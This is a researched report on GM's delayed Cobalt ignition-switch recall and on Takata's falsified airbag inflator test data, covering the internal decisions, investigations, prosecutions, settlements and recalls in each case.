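GM had a written procedure for recalls. Product investigators took a suspected hazard to a weekly review, where the director of the recall process, the safety director and a lawyer decided whether it might be a safety defect. If so, one committee worked out how to carry out a recall, another made a recommendation, and three vice presidents decided. The committee stages usually took about a week. The investigators had brought the Cobalt's stalling to the weekly review within days in 2005, but in 2012, when they knew that people had died, they did not bring the switch to the review.

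Instead, the safety attorney asked a vice president to be the problem's "Executive Champion" and push it forward. At their first meeting, on May 15, the vice president asked for more scientific proof, which the group obtained a week later. The group kept meeting at long intervals into early 2013. Prosecutors later described this as taking the matter "offline".

One of several executives who served as champion explained that the group already knew the cause. It was looking for the best repair and trying to establish exactly which cars to recall. Some members wanted an affordable repair that would appeal to customers, enough spare parts, and a complete explanation of why newer cars seemed unaffected. These would help a recall go smoothly, but the five-day rule does not let a company wait for them. GM could have reported the cars it knew were faulty and worked out the rest afterward.

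On April 23, weeks after hearing about the salvage yard, the manager of product investigations wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about low torque in the Cobalt since 2005. Prosecutors called the claim inexplicable.

That October the safety director and other GM staff met NHTSA officials in Washington and described GM's recall process as uniform and prompt. They did not mention the switch. Meanwhile, GM dealers, who knew nothing of the problem, sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch. GM certified these cars as safe after an inspection of more than a hundred components, including the ignition system.

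### How a plaintiff's expert exposed the change

GM's investigators still could not explain why the switches got stronger partway through the 2007 model year. The answer came from the lawsuit over Brooke Melton's death in Georgia, when an expert for her family took apart an old switch and a newer one and compared them. GM had denied in that case changing anything that affected the switch's torque.

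On April 29, 2013, the family's lawyer questioned DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, under oath. The lawyer showed him X-ray photographs of the switch from Melton's car and of one from a later Cobalt. The plunger in Melton's switch was much shorter, but DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference. According to Fortune (2014), he had also denied any relevant change in 2009, when a GM safety engineer asked him directly.

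The day after his testimony, DeGiorgio took apart two switches himself and saw the same difference. He has acknowledged realizing then that he must have ordered the change. He recalls telling his boss and another supervisor, and being told to let the legal department handle it.

GM now had its missing explanation, but in early May the safety attorney approved another study, by an outside expert hired for the Melton lawsuit. The investigator understood that he should put his own work on hold until the expert had finished. By July the expert had confirmed what DeGiorgio saw in a day. In the meantime, on June 22, a 23-year-old man died near Roxton Pond, Quebec, when his 2007 Cobalt ran into trees with the key in Accessory, according to its recorder, and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

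GM's outside lawyers urged the company to settle with Melton's family, warning that the family's lawyer could "compellingly argue" that GM had known of the defect since the first Cobalts and had done essentially nothing for nine years. The next day, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, whose agency still did not know about the switch, emailed GM's safety director to complain that the company was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act" on other defects. GM settled with the family at the end of August for $5 million.

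### From November to February

In late October 2013 Delphi, the switch's supplier, sent GM documents proving that DeGiorgio had approved the change in 2006. GM put the matter into its recall process only after receiving them. GM took it up at the weekly review on November 5, after about 804 days of formal investigation.

Two days later GM staff met NHTSA again and presented figures on how quickly the company handled recalls. They said GM had taken an average of 13 days in 2012 to get from the start of the formal process to a decision, but the company took 87 days for the ignition switch.

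The vice presidents could have considered the recall on November 18, but staff called the issue complex and postponed the decision to December 3, then to December 17. The director of the recall process told one vice president that the "absolute last thing" GM should do was rush a decision and announce a defect it could not yet repair. NHTSA (2014) said that someone at GM had asked what the rush was. On December 17 the vice presidents asked for more study, and they approved the recall on January 31.

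The director's worry had some basis, since owners who hear of a danger before the parts arrive may have to keep driving the car, as Pinto owners did in the summer of 1978. But GM had known since 2005 that taking heavy items off the key ring made the switch less likely to slip. An early warning would have let drivers do this at no cost, and told them that their airbags might not work if the switch slipped.

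The February recall covered about 700,000 vehicles and left out the Saturn Ion, even though the Ion had the same switch. Some GM staff said they had thought the Ion's layout made it less dangerous, while others blamed a mistake the investigator had made in collecting crash data. GM added the Ion and other models later that month after strong criticism in the press. By March the recall covered more than two million vehicles.

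### The Valukas investigation

In March 2014, GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of a June 2014 hearing, includes his account of the investigation. In about 70 days, his team conducted about 350 interviews with 230 people and gathered more than 41 million documents, including files from top executives. The board heard the findings on June 2, and GM released the report three days later.

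Valukas described a culture at GM in which "no single person owned any decision", according to PBS. Mary Barra, who had become GM's chief executive that January, told his team about the "GM nod". Another witness described a "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show the job was somebody else's.

Written records were often missing too, which made decisions hard to trace. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. The investigators found no order forbidding notes, according to *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014).

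GM staff also avoided certain words. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a quality manager who drafted the 2005 bulletin told Valukas that GM generally avoided "stall" in bulletins because it was a "hot" word that might suggest GM should recall the car. NHTSA found that GM's training materials discouraged words such as "defect", much as Ford's legal office had once forbidden "problem". A company has a reason to stop employees from exaggerating in documents that a jury may later read, but an engineer who cannot call something a defect will find it harder to persuade anyone to recall it.

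Some employees were afraid to raise safety concerns. An employee named Oakley told the investigators that he was reluctant to push hard because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. At the House hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, connected this with Courtland Kelley, a GM employee who had threatened to blow the whistle on a faulty fuel line.

The Valukas report was less definite than GM's account of it about whether cost-cutting contributed to the delay. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* quotes Barra as saying that Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost. But Valukas also wrote that he could not conclude that "the atmosphere of cost-cutting had no impact" on the delay. Both statements can be true, because the engineers of 2005 weighed costs without believing that safety was at stake.

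### GM's lawyers

GM's in-house lawyers were unusually well placed to see the problem, because they received crash claims, expert reports and warnings from outside law firms. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They said the engineers were working on a solution but had not yet found one. The new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

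Valukas found that GM's lawyers did not alert Michael Millikin, the general counsel, even though outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. The legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel, who reviewed the report for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, suggested that GM's lawyers had confused two roles. A lawyer defending a lawsuit tries to limit what the client pays, but one advising the same company should also tell it not to sell or ignore a dangerous product, and should check that someone has acted. Wendel noted that the lawyers were experienced and had senior managers' trust, and that some of them ran committees that made recall decisions.

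ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, written for in-house lawyers, objects that Valukas judged GM's lawyers with hindsight. He faulted them for missing a trend in the claims but published no statistical test for one. If a large carmaker handles hundreds of other claims, a rise from three to twelve a year in claims about one part may be chance. Claims can also rise because plaintiffs' lawyers have heard about a successful case. The article adds that GM's written policy told lawyers to report violations of law but was less clear about safety problems.

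This is a reasonable defense of lawyers who saw a handful of crashes in 2007 or 2008, but not of those who knew about the switch in 2012, because by then an engineer had identified the cause and nobody needed to find a trend. The same article argues that Valukas may have been too lenient with senior lawyers, who should have made it normal for junior staff to bring them bad news. At the Senate hearing where Valukas testified that July, Senator Claire McCaskill asked how Millikin had kept his job after such a failure in his department.

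Valukas also found that Barra and earlier chief executives had not known about the switch. Barra testified that she learned in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on January 31 that it involved the ignition switch. Jim Federico, an executive who joined the search for a solution in 2012, reported directly to her for part of the time he worked on it, but she said he never told her about the problem.

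### Neglect or concealment

Murphy summarized Valukas's conclusion as "incompetence and neglect", with no cover-up. Valukas told the House subcommittee that he would have called it a cover-up if someone had known that information concerned safety and deliberately concealed it. He said he had found no evidence that anyone had done this in connection with the Cobalt recall.

GM's admissions in September 2015 are hard to reconcile with that. The company admitted that, from about the spring of 2012, certain employees, including the safety director and the safety attorney, knew the switch was a safety defect and took steps to keep it out of the normal recall process. It also admitted that some of its staff had given NHTSA incomplete and misleading presentations. Prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal a deadly defect from its regulator. In a statement released by the U.S. Attorney's Office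 for the Southern District of New York, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said GM had "actively concealed the truth".

The two accounts differ partly because Valukas and the prosecutors were answering different questions. Valukas was explaining a delay of more than ten years, and for most of that time GM's engineers did not realize that the switch disabled the airbags. Prosecutors charged only GM's conduct after some of the engineers had realized this. They also had to decide whether GM had committed a crime, a question that Valukas expressly left to the government.

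His definition of a cover-up also excluded some conduct the prosecutors thought important, such as keeping "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin. If the manager responsible believed stalling was not a safety problem, he was not hiding what he considered safety information.

The two accounts do conflict, though, on the last 20 months. Valukas said nobody had deliberately withheld information they considered to be about safety, but GM later admitted that people who knew of a safety defect had not disclosed it. The admission is the better evidence, and it fits the dates of the meetings. It does not show that anyone meant to hide the defect forever, since the group expected a recall and wanted to prepare for it. But GM's staff withheld information that NHTSA and the owners needed during those months.

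Jennings (2016) compared the case with other corporate scandals and found that in all of them the lapses developed over years while many insiders knew about the growing problem. That pattern is consistent with both explanations. GM discovered the defect late after years of neglect, and some employees then had to explain the long delay as well as the defect.

### Jenner & Block's ties to GM

Critics doubted that Valukas could judge GM fairly. Insurance Journal (2014), carrying a Reuters report, described his firm, Jenner & Block, as GM's outside counsel. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a strongly anti-corporate outlet, noted that Valukas had represented GM in a government inquiry into its pension accounting, which ended without allegations of misconduct. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". The Center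 complained that he had ignored the death and injury reports GM sent to NHTSA and had left out evidence that senior managers already regarded stalling as a safety defect.

Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, replied in effect that his team had tested employees' statements against documents and other witnesses rather than simply repeating them. He said GM had given the team unrestricted access, and he promised to tell the board if new information changed the findings.

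Valukas had less access outside GM. Delphi had tested the weak switch, but he had only limited access to its records and none to its employees, according to WBOI (2014). He also wrote to the main plaintiffs' lawyers, including the lawyer in the case that exposed the part change, and none replied. They may have had good reasons not to help a firm working for GM, but as a result he heard much more from GM's side on whether it had answered their requests for documents honestly.

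GM's later admissions support much of what Valukas found about the years before 2012, including the approval of a substandard switch and the failure to understand how it affected the airbags. They contradict him mainly on deliberate concealment, where GM, his client, had the most to lose. This doesn't prove that he softened his findings, because prosecutors had over a year longer to investigate. But his firm both conducted the internal investigation and defended GM in the criminal case, and prosecutors gave GM credit for that investigation when they agreed to defer the charges.

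### A company charged, and no individuals

In May 2014, GM agreed to pay NHTSA a $35 million penalty for breaking the five-day rule (NHTSA, 2014). In September 2015, it forfeited $900 million under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement covering two charges, one for concealing the defect from NHTSA and one for wire fraud. The fraud charge was based partly on used cars that GM had certified as safe.

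Prosecutors charged no individuals, PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported, and some critics told PBS that the government had been too lenient. Preet Bharara, the U.S. attorney, told reporters that his office applied the laws "as we find them, not as we wish they might be", according to Courthouse News.

Two notes in the statement of facts help explain what he meant. Missing the deadline for reporting a defect was a civil violation, not a crime, so prosecutors had to prove that someone had broken another law, such as the one against deceiving a federal agency. The duty to report also belonged to GM as a company, and no employee, including the safety director, could declare a defect to NHTSA until the three vice presidents had decided that one existed. An employee who said nothing was therefore not personally breaking the reporting rule, and the vice presidents did not receive the matter until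 late 2013. Prosecutors could combine what many people knew and did into a case against GM, but to convict an individual they would have had to prove that person's intent.

The agreement did not protect individuals from later prosecution. It barred GM from contradicting the statement of facts in other lawsuits, which made the admissions useful to people suing the company.

### The compensation fund

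GM hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the September 11 victims' compensation fund, to pay people hurt by the switch. He began taking claims on August 1, 2014. GM set no limit on total payments and could not appeal his decisions.

Feinberg's rules were more generous than a court might have been. GM's 2009 bankruptcy gave the new company legal protection from many claims over earlier crashes, but Feinberg accepted those claims on the same terms as later ones. People who had already settled with GM could apply for more money. He considered only whether the switch had caused the crash, not whether the driver had been drunk, speeding or using a phone. A family could see his offer before deciding whether to accept it and give up the right to sue.

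The 124 deaths that Feinberg accepted and the 15 that GM acknowledges measure different things. GM counts only deaths in which airbags may have failed, while the fund also covered pedestrians and people in other vehicles, whom a Cobalt's airbags could not have protected. A sudden loss of power steering can cause a fatal crash even if every airbag works. The fund's total is therefore a better guide to the harm the switch caused, though Feinberg was deciding whom to pay, not studying each crash scientifically.

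### GM's reforms and whether they worked

Fifteen employees lost their jobs over the switch, and GM disciplined five others. Atlanta Black Star reported that those who left included a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases.

GM also changed how it handled hazards. It appointed Jeff Boyer to a new post, vice president of global vehicle safety, and gave him a senior attorney to help share information across the company. It added 35 safety investigators. Through a program called Speak Up for Safety, it encouraged employees to report hazards and promised to recognize those who did. Barra committed to following all of Valukas's roughly 90 recommendations.

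The criminal agreement also required an independent monitor for three years. Bart Schwartz, a former federal prosecutor, took the role in October 2015, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*United States v. General Motors Company*). His duties, which matched several of the failures in the case, were to review whether GM corrected earlier safety assurances that turned out to be false, whether engineering analyses from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls, whether staff followed the recall process, and how GM dealt with known defects in certified used cars. Employees could contact him anonymously, and GM could not punish them for it. Like Toyota's monitor, he could not rule on whether a particular recall decision was right.

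The clearest early sign of change was the number of recalls. By mid-June 2014 GM had announced 44 that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles worldwide. One included the 2006 Chevrolet Impala. In October 2005 a GM employee had hit a pothole in an Impala at 45 mph, and the ignition had switched off while another car was close behind her. She wrote to colleagues that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the model almost nine years later, two days before Barra testified to the House. Barra said GM now treated a stall caused by a defect as a safety issue, which its engineers had failed to do in 2005.

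Those recalls show that GM could act on old warnings when Congress and prosecutors were watching. They are weaker evidence that GM would respond faster to an engineer's unwelcome finding without that scrutiny. Barra told the subcommittee that Oakley, the employee who had been afraid to press safety concerns, was now raising them and that GM was investigating. But Representative Diana DeGette said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals had made employees more paranoid about losing their jobs.

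A better test would be the time from an employee's first warning to the recall, including warnings that never entered the formal process. Simpler averages can mislead. In a November 2013 presentation, GM reported that the average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012, but it had not yet recalled the switch, so the figures left out its worst delay. Schwartz could look for such cases, but his reports went to GM and the prosecutors, and his confidentiality agreement kept him from publishing what he learned from the company.

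## Takata airbag inflators, 1990s to the present: falsified test data

Airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata could inflate with too much force. The inflator, the metal canister that produces the gas, sometimes burst and threw fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people in the United States have died this way, some of them in minor collisions. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data on its inflators over about 15 years. But the false data may not have hidden the weakness that caused most of the deaths, and Honda, in whose cars most of the victims died, knew of burst inflators years before the large recalls.

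### Why the inflators burst

When a car's sensors detect a crash, they send a signal that ignites a solid propellant inside the inflator. The propellant gives off gas that fills the airbag within a fraction of a second. A solid burns only at its surface, so Takata pressed the propellant into dense tablets and wafers that would burn at a predictable rate. If a wafer is full of tiny pores, hot gas gets inside and much more of the propellant burns at once. The pressure can then rise faster than the gas can escape into the bag.

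Takata had used a propellant based on a compound called tetrazole. In the late 1990s it began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of fertilizers and explosives. These could be smaller and cheaper, and they gave off less toxic fumes, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by Senate Commerce Committee staff working for Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat.

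Ammonium nitrate has two drawbacks in a car. Its crystals change structure as they warm and cool, and it absorbs moisture. Takata used a "phase-stabilized" version, which was supposed to solve the first problem, but moisture could still damage it. The company's engineers knew this, and explained in an October 2006 patent application that moisture could seep into the propellant during manufacture and after the inflator was in a car.

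By 2015, Fraunhofer ICT, a German research institute that Takata hired, had worked out how the inflators probably failed. In a hot, humid place such as Florida, a little moisture gets into the inflator over several years. As the car repeatedly heats up and cools down, the damp propellant slowly becomes more porous. In a crash it burns too fast, and the canister bursts. Rocket engineers hired by ten carmakers reached a similar conclusion in 2016. NHPR's *Scientists Discover What Made Takata Air Bags Explode* reported that they blamed humidity, faults in design and manufacturing, and the ammonium nitrate itself.

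Mistakes at Takata's factories left some propellant weak from the start. At Moses Lake, Washington, an operator turned off the function that automatically rejected poorly compressed wafers, so some bad ones may have gone into inflators between 2000 and 2002. At Monclova, Mexico, moisture may have reached propellant before workers sealed it in. For years Takata blamed bad batches like these and recommended recalls only for the cars that contained them.

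Meanwhile, Takata tightened its moisture limit for one type of propellant tablet. It lowered the limit from 0.20 percent to 0.12 percent in 2010, and to 0.07 percent in 2014 at Honda's request. These changes could have been ordinary improvements, but cars on the road still had inflators made under the older limits.

### Fifteen years of altered reports

Carmakers set performance limits for inflators, and Takata had to show with tests that its inflators met them. Its American subsidiary tested each new design, then a few inflators from the production line, and later samples from regular batches. Takata usually could not sell an airbag until it had given the carmaker a report showing that the production inflators had passed.

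In a statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Takata admitted falsifying these reports. From about 2000, it knew that some of its ammonium nitrate inflators missed the carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. Its staff removed, changed or invented results before sending them to customers. Most of the false data concerned the toxicity of the gas or "ballistics" (the energy an inflator produces). Too little energy leaves the bag underinflated, and too much can burst the canister.

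Three Takata executives called falsifying test data "XX-ing" and discussed it by email. In February 2004, one wrote that he was "manipulating" results for an inflator a carmaker had ordered. A year later, another said they had "no choice" but to send a customer altered data, and a colleague agreed. In April 2005, an executive instructed a junior engineer, "Please do XX." That June, one told the others they needed to "cross the bridge together."

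According to Safety Research & Strategies (2017), Takata's staff mostly removed the most extreme test results so that the inflators looked more consistent. This was dangerous even if the average stayed within the limits, because Takata sold tens of millions of these inflators, and the rare one that produces far too much pressure can kill someone.

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2016) of the three men alleges a more serious case, in which Shinichi Tanaka told a junior engineer to remove ruptures from a report for a carmaker. Months later, it alleges, Hideo Nakajima signed an internal document that compared the false report with the real results and noted that the report included "data that does not exist". These details remain allegations because Takata's admissions do not cover them.

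Around 2008, when inflators had begun to burst in customers' cars, the executives kept withholding the true results. Takata had set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline in about 2006, but neither exposed the fraud, even though staff often discussed it openly. Senior executives knew of at least some of the falsification by 2009, when they had a report documenting it. Until 2015, Takata disciplined nobody, and the people most involved kept their jobs or were promoted.

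GM's engineers had believed for years that a stalling engine was only an annoyance. Takata's executives were less likely to have made that kind of mistake, because hiding a failed test requires knowing that it failed. They could still have told themselves that the carmakers' limits were stricter than safety required. The plea agreement mentions inflexible production deadlines as another motive.

### Engineers who objected

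Some of Takata's American engineers protested in writing. Nelson's staff at the Senate Commerce Committee published several of their messages in a second report, in February 2016.

In 2004 an engineering manager at a Michigan plant complained that colleagues could "selectively modify" the test data he sent them before it reached Asian customers. "How do we make this stop?" he asked. In January 2005 Bob Schubert, an airbag production engineer, wrote a memo to the group vice president for engineering and quality assurance, listing eight changes to reports on the PSDI-5 inflator. Some turned failed tests into passes, some removed results, and some altered figures that were already within the customer's limits. Schubert called the reports "a clear misrepresentation of the facts". The following month, the executives in the plea agreement told each other that they had no choice but to alter data.

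Schubert took specific examples to a vice president, whereas people at Ford and GM often failed to take a hazard to anyone with the power to act. His evidence made no visible difference. Takata later admitted that senior managers at its American subsidiary had received complaints about the integrity of its data and that the company had not recognized them as warnings.

In 2006 another engineering manager wrote that colleagues had "cherry picked" results and intimidated someone into producing "fictitious" reports. In the same exchange, a quality manager in Mexico warned that a customer who audited the records would find many failures, sometimes 38 percent in a week.

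Takata disputed much of this. It told the Senate staff that it could not substantiate the 2004 complaint, and that the people who wrote the 2006 emails had no first-hand knowledge and were exaggerating. It said the worst manipulation had happened in 2000, and that none of it was related to the defects behind the recalls. Less than a year later, Takata admitted that its executives were altering data in 2004 and 2005, so the engineers' complaints were broadly right. The admission does not settle whether the altered tests were connected to the ruptures.

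The falsification continued after people had died. In 2010, after two recalls and the deaths of two Honda drivers, engineers found that an experimental inflator had poor welds and too small a margin of strength. According to an internal presentation, Takata's staff in Japan received these results "but altered them and reported good results to Honda". Takata said this design never went into production.

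In March 2013 Takata asked a director in its inflator division to give a carmaker a presentation on which vehicles a recall should cover. He refused, and in his personal notes he called the reason for excluding some inflators made in 2002 "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records". He took his concerns to the senior vice president for quality assurance, who said somebody else would give the presentation. He also felt obliged to report them to the head of human resources.

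These notes are one man's account of a dispute he was part of, but he seems to have been right about the records. In April 2013 Takata told NHTSA about faulty passenger-side inflators and gave cutoff dates in September and October 2002, probably the limits he had objected to. In June 2014 it told carmakers that its records were incomplete and that it could not always tell which batch of propellant was in a given inflator. It then recommended a wider recall.

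### The halted audits

Takata also suspended its global safety audits from 2009 to 2011 for financial reasons, according to emails described in the 2015 report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. In March 2011 a senior vice president asked the company's director of inflator and propellant safety when he would next inspect the plants. The director suggested the fall, and the vice president answered, "Don't wait till Fall."

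The director visited Monclova that May. Managers had ordered staff to clear up old problems before he came, and the plant had carried out its own inspection the day before. He still found open bags of ammonium nitrate, propellant on the assembly line floor, and scrapped or contaminated propellant stored near good material. He noted that his report would not go to headquarters in Tokyo.

Before the auditor's next visit, in November, staff realized that the plant had no safety committee. A superintendent proposed naming the inflator managers as its members and citing the weekly staff meeting as evidence that the committee met. The assembly quality manager objected that the auditor would want something more convincing.

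Takata replied that the Senate staff had misunderstood the audits. In a statement carried by IndustryWeek, the company said they concerned "the safe handling by employees of pyrotechnic materials", not the quality or safety of the product. This is partly convincing, because propellant on the floor endangers workers, and Takata had good reason to worry about them after part of its Monclova plant exploded in 2006. But an open bag of ammonium nitrate can take in moisture, and contaminated propellant stored beside good propellant can end up in an inflator. The audits therefore found problems that could affect the product, and Takata went about two years without them.

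Other messages from Monclova were plainly about quality. In March 2011 a supervisor, Guillermo Apud, sent colleagues an email with the subject line "Defectos y defectos y defectos!!!!" after a carmaker received a badly welded inflator. He wrote that an unwelded part meant "one life less". The next month he reported that someone had found chewing gum in an inflator.

Some of the pressure on the factories came from the carmakers. To save money, they had parts delivered only as needed, and Takata workers heard that a late shipment could cost the company tens of thousands of dollars for every minute a car plant stood idle. Two former quality managers told the New York Times that production plants resisted taking back inflators that might be wet or damaged. One said the plant would tell him to "just ship it" when he asked what would happen if his own daughter bought a car with a bad airbag.

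### Were the carmakers only victims?

The plea agreement describes the carmakers as the victims of Takata's fraud. They paid more than $1 billion for tens of millions of airbag systems with substandard inflators. According to the agreement, if they had seen the real test results, they would have refused the inflators or insisted that Takata fix them first.

The law partly explains this description. Prosecutors charged Takata with wire fraud, which means deceiving someone to get money or property, and the carmakers had paid Takata. Safety Research & Strategies accepted that point but dismissed the rest as "Nonsense!" It argued that the carmakers had plenty of warning and chose the inflators because they were cheap.

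GM's first evidence against Takata's propellant, ammonium nitrate, came from a competitor. In the late 1990s GM asked Autoliv, a Swedish airbag maker, to match the price of Takata's airbags, which were several dollars cheaper than its rivals'. Autoliv's engineers examined Takata's inflators, decided that ammonium nitrate was too dangerous to use in them, and reportedly told GM and other carmakers so. GM could reasonably have discounted the warning, because Autoliv was losing a sale and had an obvious motive to criticize the cheaper product, but it could also have asked for independent tests.

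Safety Research & Strategies also pointed out that carmakers approve suppliers only after studying how a part might fail and how serious each failure would be. Such a study should have ranked a burst canister among the most serious failures. Takata admitted that it had few internal controls before 2006, a weakness its customers' auditors might have noticed.

An independent team audited Takata's test data for Honda in 2015 and found numerous examples of manipulation. Yet for three of the four inflator designs it studied, the team identified no potential safety risk in Honda's cars from the audited data. For the fourth, it found signs of a "burn through" problem that Takata had apparently never solved. It found no peak pressure in the validation tests high enough to cause an explosive rupture. Safety Research & Strategies concluded that honest reports would not have changed the carmakers' decisions.

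The audit also supports Takata's claim that the altered data had nothing to do with the recalls. That claim is hard to reconcile with Takata's admission that its reports concealed inflator ruptures during tests, but the audit covered only four designs in one company's cars, while the plea covered sales to many carmakers. The false reports also may not have hidden the main danger, because the propellant usually took years of heat and humidity to deteriorate. Tests of new inflators might have revealed little about this even if Takata had reported every result.

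Honest reports would have shown the carmakers that some inflators were failing. A carmaker that discovered Takata was inventing results would also have had reason to doubt everything else Takata said. That mattered after 2004, when Honda was relying on Takata to explain why inflators were bursting.

Some victims' lawyers worried about the plea. Kevin Dean, who represented people suing the carmakers, told the court that the plea's "inaccurate, incomplete and misleading" account could help those companies avoid liability, Fortune (2017) reported.

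### What Honda knew

A Takata inflator burst in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, and Takata blamed an overloaded inflator. Another burst in a 2002 Honda Accord in Alabama in 2004. Honda filed an early warning report on the Accord, one of 245 it sent NHTSA that year about incidents involving death or injury. Honda says Takata assured it that the rupture was an anomaly, but Safety Research & Strategies maintains that Honda itself passed the rupture off as an anomaly and waited a year to tell Takata.

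Two former Takata employees told the New York Times that after the Alabama rupture the company secretly tested 50 airbag inflators taken from scrapyards, and that two of them cracked. They said engineers began designing repairs, but executives stopped the work and ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the Senate committee that it had tested no scrapyard airbags in 2004. The former employees' account remains unproven, since they spoke to a newspaper and not under oath.

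In the first half of 2007 Honda reported three more ruptures to Takata, all in 2001 Civics. Takata found that workers had assembled all three inflators within about two weeks of each other in the fall of 2000. It suspected that damp propellant had lost density over time, and gave Honda this analysis in September 2007. Honda issued its first recall, of 3,940 cars, in November 2008.

That fourteen-month gap is far longer than the five-day rule would allow if Honda already knew of a defect. In Honda's defense, Takata had only a theory in 2007, and its further tests were inconclusive. Takata recommended a recall in October 2008, after a fourth rupture. But three burst inflators in the same model, all made in the same two weeks, were strong evidence of a defect, even if nobody could yet explain it.

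In 2009 two Honda drivers died, apparently from inflator fragments. Honda recalled about 440,000 more vehicles that July, and in February 2010 it expanded the recall to every driver's airbag inflator with propellant from one press. By the end of 2011 it had added more than a million vehicles, partly because it had lost track of about 2,400 replacement inflators and had to recall every car that might contain one.

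In November 2009, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Honda had acted too slowly. It closed the inquiry the following May, concluding that Honda's decisions were timely and its recalls the right size. Later recalls showed that the earlier ones had been too small. Safety Research & Strategies alleges that Honda knew of 11 ruptures and at least one death by 2009 and concealed this from the agency, but it doesn't explain exactly what Honda left out. In January 2015, NHTSA announced a $70 million fine against Honda for failing to submit early warning reports and warranty claims. The fine shows that NHTSA had been working from incomplete filings, but it does not prove that Honda hid those particular ruptures.

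Honda also influenced the design. In 2000 Takata was testing propellant wafers in two shapes, called the shark fin and the batwing. The shark fin failed one test. Takata argued that it could fix the problem and that shark fins would have a more consistent density, but Honda insisted on batwings four months before production was due to start. To make enough of them, Takata had to use the Stokes press, which was intended for research, and Honda's early recalls concerned propellant from that press. This account comes from a report that Takata had to submit to NHTSA, and Takata had a strong reason to share the blame. Even if the account is accurate, Honda chose the shape and the deadline but did not decide to send out poorly pressed wafers.

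In 2010 the two companies hired scientists from Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Berkeley. In 2012 the Penn State team published a warning that a sudden rise in pressure could make Takata's propellant burn much faster than expected. Honda took part in the discussions, so it was investigating seriously, but it also had early evidence that the propellant itself might be at fault, not just a few bad batches.

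In November 2014, NHTSA demanded a national recall of certain driver's airbags. The companies had been replacing these inflators only in humid regions, but one had burst elsewhere. Honda agreed to replace them throughout the country, but Takata refused to declare a national defect until May 2015.

Takata lied to Honda and was still doing so in 2010, but Honda also had warnings of its own. It knew that inflators had ruptured, paid settlements to the people hurt in 2007, and kept buying the inflators. Most other carmakers had less evidence of the defect. In 2010 Takata told NHTSA that it had sold no similar inflators to anyone but Honda. Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW issued recalls in 2013, and others, such as Subaru, followed in 2014 or later. By then they could all have read about the ruptures in Honda's public recall notices.

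### The $1 billion settlement

Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on February 27, 2017, and Judge George Caram Steeh sentenced it the same day. GM and Toyota, by contrast, had obtained deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors said in the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* that they had not been more lenient because the fraud had lasted about 15 years, involved executives and put drivers and passengers at risk.

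Of the $1 billion, Takata paid $25 million as a fine and agreed to pay $125 million to people its inflators had injured and $850 million to carmakers, mainly toward the cost of recalls. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the fine would have been between $771 million and $1.54 billion. Prosecutors accepted far less because Takata could not afford both a fine that large and the compensation. Takata also received three years' probation and an independent monitor.

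Carmakers therefore got 85 percent of the money. Safety Research & Strategies called the victims' share a pittance and suspected that the government had arranged the deal so that a buyer could take over Takata without the cost of the recalls. Takata's chief executive, Shigehisa Takada, described the agreement as "a key milestone" in attracting investment, according to Fortune (2017). Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017) reported that Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017 because of its recall liabilities.

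There is a case for paying the carmakers, because they had to replace the inflators whether or not Takata survived. But paying them makes more sense if they were as innocent as the plea agreement says.

Prosecutors also charged individuals, which they had not done at GM or Toyota. In December 2016, a grand jury indicted Tanaka, Nakajima and a third executive, Tsuneo Chikaraishi, each on one count of conspiracy and five of wire fraud. All three are Japanese citizens and were living in Japan. The U.S. attorney in Detroit, Barbara McQuade, said that Japan would decide whether to send them to the United States, according to Michigan Public's *Takata pleads guilty to knowingly selling faulty airbags*. The Justice Department's web page *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)* still listed the case as pending when it was last updated in September 2023.

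### Recalls without an end

The American recalls cover about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA. Many cars had more than one of the inflators, so the number of vehicles is lower than the 67 million that news reports often give. Worldwide, carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles.

NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths from Takata inflators in the United States, and more than 400 people have reported injuries. At least 20 of the deaths were in Honda vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Confirming a death can take years. Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024) reported that NHTSA confirmed the 28th death in September 2024, when Honda sent it new information about a driver who had died in Alabama in 2018.

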